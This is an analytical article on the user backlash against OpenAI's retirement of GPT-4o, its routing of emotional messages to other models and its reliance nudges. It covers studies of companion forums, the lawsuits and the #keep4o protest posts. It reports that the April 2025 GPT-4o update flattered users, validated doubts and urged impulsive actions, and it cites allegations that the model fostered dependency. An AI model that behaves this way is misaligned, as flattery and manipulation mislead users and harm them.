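# The user backlash against ChatGPT's protective measures: #keep4o, safety routing and reliance nudges

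## GPT-4o, the people attached to it, and why OpenAI intervened

ChatGPT is a chatbot from the American company OpenAI. From May 2024 until August 2025 its default model was GPT-4o, whose warm and agreeable manner some users came to love. When OpenAI replaced it with a newer model, GPT-5, many of them protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Over the following months the dispute widened to include how far a company should go in protecting adults from its own product.

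Users objected to three measures. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, soon brought it back, and retired it for good on 13 February 2026. From September 2025, it routed messages that its software classified as sensitive or emotional to a different model from the one the user had selected. It also discouraged people from relying on the chatbot, through reminders to take a break and replies that encouraged them to turn to other people.

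Critics called this paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices, without their consent, for their own good. A company that drops an old model because it costs too much to run is not being paternalistic, even if its customers object, because it isn't acting for their good. Philosophers distinguish soft paternalism, which means intervening only when a choice is ill-informed or not really the person's own (because of a delusion, for example), from hard paternalism, which means overriding a competent adult who knows the risks. OpenAI mostly defended itself on soft grounds, by pointing to users in distress, but many of the people who complained said they were not in distress.

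### How a model change reaches the user

A model is a trained neural network that writes replies, and ChatGPT is an app that can pass a message to any of several models. Free users mostly got OpenAI's default model, while subscribers could pick another from a menu. So a GPT-4o user might have chosen it carefully or never have heard its name.

OpenAI also kept training GPT-4o under the same name after release. Within a year, it had put out five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users and one default personality for all of them.

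Replacing the model could go badly for someone with a named companion in the app. The companion consists of stored text (the user's standing instructions, facts saved to memory and the conversation so far) and the model that reads this text and writes the next reply. If OpenAI swaps the model, the stored text stays the same, but a different model interprets it. Humour, length of answer and willingness to flirt come largely from training, and the user can carry them over only by describing them to the new model.

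The best record of how this felt comes from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum on Reddit for people in relationships with chatbots. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, a study from the MIT Media Lab, put about 17% of the posts they collected under the heading of model updates and loss. Roughly a quarter of those dealt with rupture or bereavement, particularly over the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Members had worked out remedies. Some asked the model to describe its own style and pasted the description into their settings as "voice DNA"; others kept logs of important conversations, or repeated a small daily ritual. One member credited such a ritual with getting a companion safely across to GPT-5. Another reported that GPT-5 had flatly disowned the old companion and refused to pretend otherwise. (A model has no special insight into whether it is the same being as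 its predecessor, so the reply settles nothing, but one can see why it hurt.)

### Who the users were

Many people used GPT-4o as a tool for drafting, studying or working through a problem. If the model changed, they stood to lose prompts and habits suited to the way it responded, which is a real loss but an ordinary one in software.

Others used ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". OpenAI said this use was more common by May 2025 than it had been even a year earlier, and admitted that it had not been a primary focus of the company's safety work. The third group, people who said they were in a relationship with the chatbot, is the smallest and by far the best studied.

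These groups overlap. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that only about one post in six described how a member's relationship began. Of those, about 61% described a bond the member had not sought, most often one that grew out of using the chatbot for work or another practical task. The other 39% had set out to find companionship or support, so the researchers' conclusion that such relationships rarely begin intentionally is too strong. Still, unplanned bonds were common, which helps explain why ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not build as a companion, appeared in 36.7% of posts, against 1.6% for Replika, a purpose-built companion app. A member named Chris similarly told Information Age that either someone introduces you to the idea and you explore it on purpose, or the connection develops unexpectedly.

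For their sample, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took the forum's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, sort them by theme, benefit and harm. The main results were these:

| What the post described | Share of all posts |
|---|---|
| Less loneliness | 12.2% |
| Support available at any hour | 11.9% |
| A safe place to express feelings | 9.9% |
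| Better mental health | 6.2% |
| Help through a crisis | 4.2% |
| Emotional dependency or addiction | 9.5% |
| Confusion about what is real | 4.6% |
| Avoiding relationships with people | 4.3% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.7% |

In 25.4% of posts, the writer described a clear net benefit to their life, and in 3.0% a clear net harm. That ratio is limited evidence in GPT-4o's favor, because nearly 70% of posts gave no basis for a verdict either way. The sample consists of popular posts in a forum that welcomes happy stories, and people whose relationships went wrong may have left. The 71% of posts that mention no harm could still include some by people who were harmed. When the researchers repeated the sorting with a second language model, the two sets of results agreed only moderately (an average correlation of about 0.5 on the single-choice questions), so small differences in the table mean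 little. The study also can't separate the chatbot's effects on people from what was already going on in their lives.

The individual posts are in some ways more informative than the percentages. One member with borderline personality disorder wrote that human conversation was exhausting because they read every small glance as a threat, and that talking to the companion restored energy they then put into human friendships. Another had applied for a 13-hour work shift to pay for access to GPT-4o. A retired man said he could do "whatever I damn well please".

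The researchers quote one post twice, first as an example of therapeutic use and later as an example of dependency. Its writer said the companion had helped more than any therapist, and that losing it felt as if "a good friend had died". Both readings are fair, which shows why the term OpenAI came to use for the problem, emotional reliance, is difficult to apply. The company defines it as attachment to the model that comes at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. Grief or love alone does not meet that definition, and attachment is much easier to find in a chat log than harm to the rest of the person's life.

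The forum grew from a little over 27,000 members at the time of the MIT study to about 28,000 in October 2025, according to The Justice's *Many people like Artificial Intelligence, some people love it* (2025), and some 48,000 around the time of GPT-4o's retirement. (The student newspaper dates its founding to August 2024, the MIT researchers to December.) Even the highest figure is fewer than one for every 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, though plenty of people in such relationships will never have joined a forum. The forum admits only adults, asks for content warnings on sensitive material, and requires posts outside designated threads to be at least 95% human-written. Its best-known rule, Rule 8, bans discussion of whether the chatbots are conscious, which the moderators say derails the community. Both this rule and the many posts that say outright that the companion is code are hard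 to reconcile with the picture of members as people who have lost track of what they are talking to.

People in these places also talk about things other than love. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) used several language models to code 5,504 posts from eight AI companion communities on Reddit. Although its search terms favoured the language of attachment, only 45% of the posts concerned the writer's own relationship with a bot. Of the 970 posts that focused on relationships, about 46% were about companionship, about 46% were about romance and 8% were sexual.

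### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's worry about GPT-4o became public through the company's own failure with sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. It can arise from the way companies train chatbots. OpenAI has a model write answers to sample prompts, rates them by several reward signals (correctness, safety and whether users like them), and adjusts the network to make highly rated answers more likely. The balance among these signals shapes the model's character.

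For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI said that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model reached all users on Friday 25 April. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday.

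Before launch, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the standard test results were good, although none of the tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

Users' approval had misled OpenAI, so in the later dispute the company had a reason to discount people who told it how much they liked a model. That reasoning is maddening for someone devoted to GPT-4o, because praise from its users can no longer count for much in the model's favour. But the episode is weaker evidence against GPT-4o as a whole than it might seem, because OpenAI removed one bad update within days and went back to an earlier GPT-4o that it considered more balanced. OpenAI did also acknowledge that it had discussed the model's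 sycophancy risks "for a while".

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) made a broader admission, that there had been instances where GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It called these instances rare but gave no figures. OpenAI introduced break reminders the same day, and said that ChatGPT should help users think through a question like whether to leave a boyfriend and decide for themselves, rather than give them an answer. Yet OpenAI set itself this test: "if someone we love turned to ChatGPT for support, would we feel reassured?" The test takes the viewpoint of a worried relative, and the user may answer it differently.

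### The lawsuits

Three weeks later, on 26 August, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put continued engagement ahead of his safety (Fortune, 2025). The same day, OpenAI published a post about improving its safeguards. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

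OpenAI had already introduced break reminders and withdrawn GPT-4o when the Raines filed their suit, so the suit cannot explain either change. Safety routing came afterwards.

More families and users sued in the following months. Twelve cases, including the Raines', are now combined under San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which Judge Stephen M. Murphy signed on 3 February 2026. OpenAI supported combining them, and the Raines opposed it. Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing plaintiffs, describes the shared issue in its *Case Update* as the allegation that GPT-4o is a defective product.

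The lawyers who asked for the cases to be joined allege that these features fostered harmful dependency: a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, persistent prompting to keep the conversation going, and constant availability that could replace human relationships. The list overlaps with the MIT table, in which support at any hour is among the benefits that forum members mentioned most. Memory also lets a companion persist from one day to the next. If the plaintiffs are right, some of the features that GPT-4o's defenders want back are defects.

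These remain allegations, and the California proceeding has moved slowly. In August 2026 a new judge, Ethan P. Schulman, was still deciding which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Four more private suits followed on 14 October, and their lawyers expect them to join the same proceeding.

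State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares the eight suits. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, with particular emphasis on children. They also cite some models' sycophancy and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and build dependency. Texas sued the same month, alleging that the chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

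## The withdrawal of GPT-4o and what the protesters wanted

### From withdrawal to retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, without warning users. During the launch broadcast, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) lists this among the things that shaped the dispute. Users complained in a Reddit Q&A with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon told them that subscribers could keep choosing GPT-4o and that OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep older models. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, which recounts the exchange in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), calls this the movement's only victory so far. GPT-4o returned within days, but only for paying users.

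Altman also promised ample notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users fifteen days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, together with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and the original GPT-5. It justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now offered what its admirers had asked for. OpenAI said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with friendlier styles and controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

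OpenAI then retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Anyone who had moved a companion to GPT-5.1 had to move it again. Business and education customers kept access to GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

OpenAI said in January that nothing would change for now in its API, the service through which developers pay to run its models in their own software. But on 17 February it removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version that most closely matched ChatGPT's GPT-4o, after giving developers notice the previous November (OpenAI, *Deprecations*). Wu points out that OpenAI never issued a fixed copy of that version. The newest fixed copy of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, before the updates of spring 2025.

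OpenAI is also retiring the fixed copies. It scheduled the oldest, from May 2024, for shutdown on 23 October 2026 and now lists the last two text versions for 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice of the January date, on 14 October, although on the same page it promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. A complaint on OpenAI's community forum about a shutdown "without required notice" therefore looks justified under the published policy. Another thread, active in November 2026, contains a request that OpenAI not drop GPT-4.1 until it has a "genuine behavioral replacement". Objections to withdrawal have thus spread to models with no reputation for friendship, among people who build software on them.

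### From "bring it back" to "don't delete it"

The largest petition, on Change.org, asks OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available as an option. It dates from April 2025, before the first withdrawal, and had 23,930 signatures on 11 October 2026. On 28 February 2026, two weeks after the retirement, about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters with placards, several hundred paper cranes and printed messages about how the model had helped in daily life.

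In a press release, the #keep4o community demanded restored access, a signed public apology and the release of the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that a network learns in training, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model without the company. The demand for the weights has gradually become central to the campaign. The petition *Save GPT-4o*, created on 1 February, asks for them under a non-commercial research licence and has drawn fewer than 500 signatures. *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* (Damore, 2026), which makes the case for neurodivergent users in particular, reported 1,234 signatures by the day after the retirement.

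In late July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI for the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the one with no fixed copy in the API. Failing that, it wanted a public promise that OpenAI would not delete them. On 7 October a long-standing supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed an "archival" release of the finished model, without training data, methods or internal tools. QbitAI reports that OpenAI had not replied to the coalition or BlueBeba by mid-October.

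The campaigners cite OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which pledged in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. The pledge is a good precedent for the smaller request, to preserve GPT-4o's weights, but not for the larger request to publish them, because Anthropic did not offer to publish its own.

The coalition's safety argument is weaker. The coalition cites OpenAI's 2024 assessment, which rated GPT-4o a low risk in cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action, but the dispute over GPT-4o, in court and elsewhere, is mainly about emotional dependence. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering April 2025 update within days because it controlled every copy. If the weights were released, nobody could withdraw every copy, and anyone running the model could leave out the age checks and break reminders. Many supporters want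 the weights released because the model would then be independent of OpenAI.

### How many people still chose it

*Save GPT-4o* calls OpenAI's figure of 0.1% skewed because ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 models, so they had to change back by hand, and because free users could not select GPT-4o.

The second objection can be checked with arithmetic. If only subscribers could choose the model, its share among them was 0.1% divided by the fraction of users who subscribed. OpenAI published no subscriber count with its figure, so we have to assume that fraction. If one user in twenty was paying, about 2% of subscribers chose GPT-4o on a given day; if one in ten was, about 1% did. These estimates assume that subscribers open ChatGPT as often as everyone else. They probably open it more, which would lower the result. The share would reach 10% only if just one user in a hundred was paying.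 The corrected share is therefore many times OpenAI's figure, but still a minority of subscribers.

The minority was large in absolute terms. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* put ChatGPT at 700 million weekly users around August 2025, and 0.1% of that is 700,000 people. The true number may be very different, since OpenAI did not say whether it meant 0.1% of daily or weekly users, and a daily count misses people who used GPT-4o only once or twice a week.

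The complaint about switching is harder to assess from outside. Some people will have stayed with whatever model the app gave them, which suggests a mild preference at most. Others may have cancelled in August, or in September when OpenAI began passing emotional messages to another model, and would not appear in a January count. Altman had said that usage would decide the model's future, and OpenAI then measured usage after putting the model behind a paywall and making another model the default. The figure is a fair reason to stop paying to run GPT-4o, but it understates how many people wanted the model by an unknown amount.

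### What the posts say

Three researchers have analysed what the protesters wrote. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected all 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. The posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten busiest wrote 28% of them. Two people read every post and noted which of ten themes it contained.

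About 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one user wrote of a companion by that name. About 13% showed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, meaning the model's integration into people's work. But most of that 13% comes from a theme called "personal relevance", which covers feeling respected, validated and understood, and only 3.7% of posts mentioned productivity or automated tasks. The attachment figure is probably too low. A third of all posts treated the model as more than a tool, a theme Lai lists under relationships, but the 27% must exclude this theme because a third is more than 27%. On this reading, the August protest was more about a relationship, and less about work, than Lai's summary suggests.

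Her main claim is that losing the choice turned private grievances into a protest about rights. To test this, she used one set of phrases to rate how strongly each post described lost choice, with coercive wording such as "forced" or "dictated" at the top of the scale, and another to find the language of rights, such as "consent" and "user control". Rights language appeared in 51.6% of the posts with coercive wording and in about 15% of the rest.

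The 51.6% figure represents 16 of 31 posts. By a standard calculation, the true rate could be between about 35% and 68%, still well above 15%, but this treats the posts as independent, and some may come from the same person. There was also no gradual rise, since posts that said plainly that users had no option, without coercive wording, used rights language no more than posts that never mentioned choice (6 out of 41). Lai therefore calls the pattern suggestive.

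The two lists of phrases may also overlap. Lai says she kept them separate, but her examples of coercive wording include "removed without consent", and her examples of rights language include "consent". If the search worked as those examples imply, one phrase could put a post in both groups, and this overlap would produce part of the link between coercive wording and rights language.

The phrase search also found only about one in eight of the posts in which human readers saw an explicit loss of choice. The error rates Lai reports imply that those readers saw it in roughly 340 posts, or 23% of the total. This is better evidence for her view than the 51.6%, because it shows that lost choice was a common complaint, nearly as common as attachment.

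Lai explains the link through psychological reactance: when people feel a freedom being taken away, they tend to want it back and resist whoever is taking it. Reactance is strongest when the restriction is open and imposed by someone else. One protester compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who pulls away a child's plate and insists that they know what the child wants.

She also draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that people unhappy with an organisation can either leave or stay and complain. If GPT-4o's admirers believed that their companion existed only inside ChatGPT, leaving meant abandoning it, so they complained. Wu's later data seem consistent with this, since only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives. But people who had happily moved to another chatbot had little reason to post under #keep4o, and members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI found ways to carry a companion from one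 model to another.

Emotion also varied with language. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, nearly all from X, and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. English speakers joked, insulted and criticised more. Naito attributes the gap to a Japanese sense of self that depends more on relationships, though he did not test this. His method probably widened the gap, because he put emotionally ambiguous posts in the more emotional category and these were more common in Japanese. That alone is unlikely to explain a difference of forty points, so English-language posts should not be treated as representing the whole movement.

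Wu's study is by far the largest. It covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, made by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, a period that includes both the first withdrawal and the retirement. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 40% contained a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. The reasons were trust and an ongoing relationship (37% of posts with a reason), the style and quality of its replies (31%), users' rights (29%), the lack of an equivalent model (28%), wider social or ethical values (25%) and help built up over a long collaboration (11%). A post could count towards two reasons.

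Nearly half of the classified posts, 48%, also made a specific demand:

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand | Share of all classified posts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain and answer for its decisions | 46.3% | 22.2% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42.1% | 20.2% |
| Stop altering the model's behaviour (routing, filters, settings) | 20.8% | 10.0% |
| Let users choose their model | 19.8% | 9.5% |
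| Stop portraying users as addicted or deluded | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Recognise the rights or welfare of users or AI | 12.2% | 5.9% |
| Give fair notice and adequate replacements | 11.6% | 5.6% |
| Preserve the model or release its weights | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Compensate users | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Wu's rules ignored hashtags when deciding what a post demanded, but every one of these posts carried #keep4o, which is itself a demand to keep the model. The results therefore don't show that the protesters wanted accountability more than they wanted GPT-4o. The figure for releasing the weights is also low partly because the data stop in March 2026.

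The classification also needs more checking. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, coded the posts. Wu has so far tested only the coding of reasons, on 200 posts. Five language models and one person agreed moderately to substantially (0.61 to 0.72 for the main categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Nobody has yet tested the coding of demands in the same way, so the table is a rough guide.

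### Lost choice or an unhealthy bond

The protesters mostly describe a dispute about who decides, but some people at OpenAI saw it differently. On 6 November 2025 a member of its technical staff who posts as roon wrote, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." (An aligned model reliably acts as people intend and in their interests.) He later apologised for the wording but kept to the argument, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. He held that training on human ratings had made GPT-4o prone to flattery, mirroring emotions and reinforcing delusions. In his view, people experienced this as care, so the campaign to save the model was itself a symptom. Altman was milder. A week before the retirement, while messages about GPT-4o filled a podcast's live chat, he said that relationships with chatbots were "no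 longer an abstract concept" and something to worry about more, Fortune (2026) reports.

Lost choice cannot be the whole explanation. Users lost the choice of all five models that OpenAI withdrew on 13 February, but they held a vigil only for GPT-4o. Wu's and Lai's figures suggest that GPT-4o mattered to many people because of their relationship with it.

Roon's inference is still weak. People protest when companies remove things they like, whether those things are good or bad for them. A campaign is evidence of an unhealthy bond only if healthy attachment would have produced a noticeably smaller campaign, and nobody has shown that. His argument also leaves users no way to object, because defending the model more strongly adds to the case against it. Evidence of damage to the rest of users' lives would support him, but none of the three studies measured that. Even so, some posts are worrying,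 such as one from a user who credited GPT-4o with ending their anxiety and depression and called it "my everything".

The two readings often fit the same person. One of Naito's Japanese posters described crying all morning over a lost bond and immediately asked to be allowed to choose the earlier model again. Naito's categories allowed only one label, so this counts as attachment. Among Wu's posts asking for GPT-4o back, 24.7% appealed to a relationship and the same share to users' rights. Among posts demanding control over the choice of model, half appealed to rights and only 11% to a relationship. Some users evidently had objections that did not depend on loving GPT-4o, but Wu's data can't show how many, because the average account posted about ten times.

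None of this describes the ordinary GPT-4o user. Wu's 6,270 accounts, gathered over eight months, amount to less than 1% of the roughly 700,000 people who may have chosen the model on a single day in January. The sample leaves out people who used it for tasks like tidying up emails and didn't mind losing it, as well as any who were too distressed or embarrassed to write about the loss in public.

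OpenAI did not give roon's reason for the retirement. It cited usage and better replacements, which are commercial reasons rather than paternalistic ones. If it privately shared his view, the way it acted is hard to defend, because people who depend on a chatbot to get through the day, more than anyone else, should not lose it overnight, as happened in August, or with fifteen days' notice. Naito recommends gradual changes, with both models available for a period. Lai recommends archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry a relationship over to a new model. These measures would have helped both dependent users and those who were merely annoyed, and OpenAI could have adopted them without having to tell the two groups apart.

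## Sending emotional messages to a different model

Subscribers got GPT-4o back in August 2025, but in late September OpenAI began safety routing, which could send a message that seemed sensitive or emotional to another model even when the user had selected GPT-4o. Many of the #keep4o posts in Wu's study demanded an end to such interference.

### What happens to a message

OpenAI already had most of the software it needed for safety routing. It had launched GPT-5 with a router that chooses between a quick chat model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Safety routing added a second criterion for switching models. When a message arrives, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) estimates whether the conversation has become sensitive. If it has, the router sends the message to another model for that one reply; otherwise, the selected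 model answers. Each message is checked separately, so GPT-4o may answer the next one.

When a message is sent to a different model, someone in the middle of a story or a conversation with a companion gets one reply in an unfamiliar voice. The effect may last longer, because that reply stays in the conversation GPT-4o uses to write its next one.

### From "acute distress" to "emotional topics"

On 2 September, a week after the Raine family sued, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said that "some sensitive conversations", such as those showing "signs of acute distress", would soon go to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking. This would happen whichever model the person had first selected. In the company's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and were better at resisting attempts to get around them.

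Few users seem to have connected this with their own chats until 27 September, when one of them published technical data showing that an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety was answering some messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day that OpenAI was testing a system that might temporarily switch models, one message at a time, when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

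Emotional topics are a much wider category than acute distress, which suggests a crisis. They include a funeral, a bad day at work and most love poems. The technology site The Decoder pointed out the difference at the time. Turley introduced the wider wording with "as we previously mentioned", although OpenAI's first post had used the narrower wording. That post did give acute distress only as an example, and it set no limit. But neither statement gave a threshold, and heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be.

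Turley also said that ChatGPT would tell people which model was active "when asked", so users had to suspect a switch before they could find out about it. The answer could also be wrong, since a model generates statements about its own name like any other text, and OpenAI's help page warned that it might be. The page told people to rely instead on a "Used GPT-5" note that appeared under some rerouted replies, which meant they learned of a switch only after it had happened. In Diana's thread on OpenAI's forum, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, one participant complained that the note was invisible in the mobile app and on a computer appeared only when the cursor passed over a tiny icon. Others evidently found it, since *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, another thread on the forum, complains about replies that carried the label.

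OpenAI also soon changed which model received these messages. According to its *Model Release Notes*, on 3 October it updated GPT-5 Instant, its quick chat model, to handle distress better. It said that Instant now did as well on such conversations as GPT-5 Thinking, and that it would route them to Instant whenever the user had selected a non-reasoning model, such as GPT-4o. The original argument for routing, that a model which reasons for longer is safer, therefore stopped applying to GPT-4o users within days.

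### The complaints

The simplest complaint was about consent. People had deliberately selected GPT-4o, and OpenAI had substituted a different model. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quotes a user who called the model menu "basically UI theater" and confirms that users could not turn the routing off.

A clearer label would have addressed the complaint about secrecy but not this one. An off switch would have addressed both, though some of the people OpenAI most wanted to protect would have used it. OpenAI could reasonably reply that someone in acute distress is badly placed to decide which model should answer. This soft paternalist argument doesn't cover someone who is merely upset, and it is weaker against someone who chose the setting in advance, while calm.

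The people whose choice of GPT-4o OpenAI overrode were all paying customers, which made matters worse. One of them, in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, objected to being unable to lock a chat to the model they were paying for. Several people in Diana's thread suspected that OpenAI was using safety as a pretext to save money, since GPT-5 was cheaper for developers to use. Another participant pointed out that prices are poor evidence of running costs. The theory also fits the original design badly, because reasoning models are expensive to run. It is harder to rule out for the period after 3 October, when OpenAI sent the messages to a quick model.

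Users gave the most vivid examples of harmless triggers in November, when OpenAI held a public question session on Reddit about GPT-5.1 and its new conversational styles. The Decoder counted more than 1,200 comments within hours, most of them sharply critical, and over 1,300 downvotes. Users reported being switched to another model after venting about work, writing something emotional with no suicidal intent, playing out fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons, or using mild romantic language. Some replies were marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini", so reasoning models were apparently still involved. One person asked why the company was "discriminating against mentally ill & neurodivergent users" who were safe and wanted to vent. OpenAI staff answered only a small fraction of the questions. The company said heavy downvoting may have hidden some answers and promised to work on the feedback.

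People who attend a question session about a model release are keen, technically minded users, while most ChatGPT users have never opened the model menu. The session shows what kinds of message could set off a switch, but not how often that happened.

Lex (2025), a pseudonymous user, tried to be more systematic in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examining 48 exchanges with a persona called Nexus. Lex found that gpt-5-chat-safety had answered messages that were affectionate or asked about the persona's own outlook. One message mainly told Nexus that something was "welcome". Forty-eight exchanges from one person's chats, sorted with the help of a language model, are not the irrefutable evidence Lex calls them, and they cannot establish the rule behind the switches. But several of the messages were cheerful, which shows that the router did not act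 solely on acute distress.

### Why most flags could be wrong

OpenAI later published figures that help explain these reports. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that 0.03% of messages indicate potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, 0.05% indicate possible suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% indicate possible psychosis or mania. The shares of weekly users are higher, at 0.15%, 0.15% and 0.07% respectively, and the categories overlap.

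Suppose a hypothetical classifier looks for heightened attachment in 1,000,000 messages, of which 300 are real cases at OpenAI's rate. It catches 95% of the real cases, or 285 messages, and wrongly flags only 1% of the other 999,700, or 9,997 messages. Under 3% of its flags are therefore right. False positives, meaning messages or users wrongly flagged as at risk, outnumber correct flags by about 35 to 1.

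The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| Harmless messages wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False positives | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 285 | 9,997 | 2.8% |
| 0.1% | 285 | about 1,000 | 22% |
| 0.01% | 285 | about 100 | 74% |

OpenAI has not said where its router would fall in this table. It acknowledges in a footnote about measuring rare conversations that catching a useful share of the unsafe ones means tolerating some false positives, and compares this to screening for a rare disease. The share of correct flags would be higher among people who chose GPT-4o if, as seems likely, more of them were strongly attached to it. If heightened attachment were ten times as common in their messages, 22% of flags would be correct even at the 1% false-alarm rate.

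The arithmetic makes the complaints about harmless triggers believable, since even a careful classifier could produce mostly false alarms. A switch is therefore weak evidence of a user's state of mind, and nobody should treat rerouted users as a group in crisis. Frequent users would also see more false alarms. At a 1% rate, someone who sends a hundred messages a day would see about one switch a day, while someone who asks for a recipe once a week might never see one.

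Another possible explanation is that the classifier was working as intended. If OpenAI meant to reroute emotional topics in general, as Turley's wording suggests, a switch after a complaint about work was not an error. Users can't tell whether a broad rule is working or a narrow one is misfiring. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the rule and its error rates.

Whether routing is justified also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the hypothetical case, routing does more good than harm if the average correct flag helps more than 35 times as much as the average false positive hurts. That could be true, since a false positive may only irritate someone for a moment, while a missed suicidal message could lead to a death. But a person who has just confided something painful may also take the sudden change of voice as a rebuff and stop talking. And a correct flag helps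 only if the substitute model gives a better answer.

### Whether the substitute answered better

OpenAI says the updated GPT-5 handles difficult conversations better than GPT-4o. For its October report, psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses to such conversations. They found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o on serious mental health symptoms (677 responses), 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide (630) and 42% fewer on emotional reliance (507).

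These are relative reductions, and OpenAI did not give the underlying rates. A 52% reduction could mean a fall from 40 bad answers in a hundred to 19, or from four to two. The company also chose conversations in which models were likely to fail, so the figures don't show how often they fail in ordinary chats. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. Two people guessing at random between two equally common verdicts would agree half the time, so the clinicians disagreed a good deal about what a good answer looks like.

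The larger difficulty is how OpenAI defined an undesired answer. It wrote detailed guidelines, with advice from clinicians, and trained the model to follow them. The results measure how well the model's answers complied with those guidelines, not whether anyone felt or fared better afterwards. This matters a lot for emotional reliance, where critics dispute the guidelines themselves, but less for suicide, since few people would object to a model that recognises the danger and points to help.

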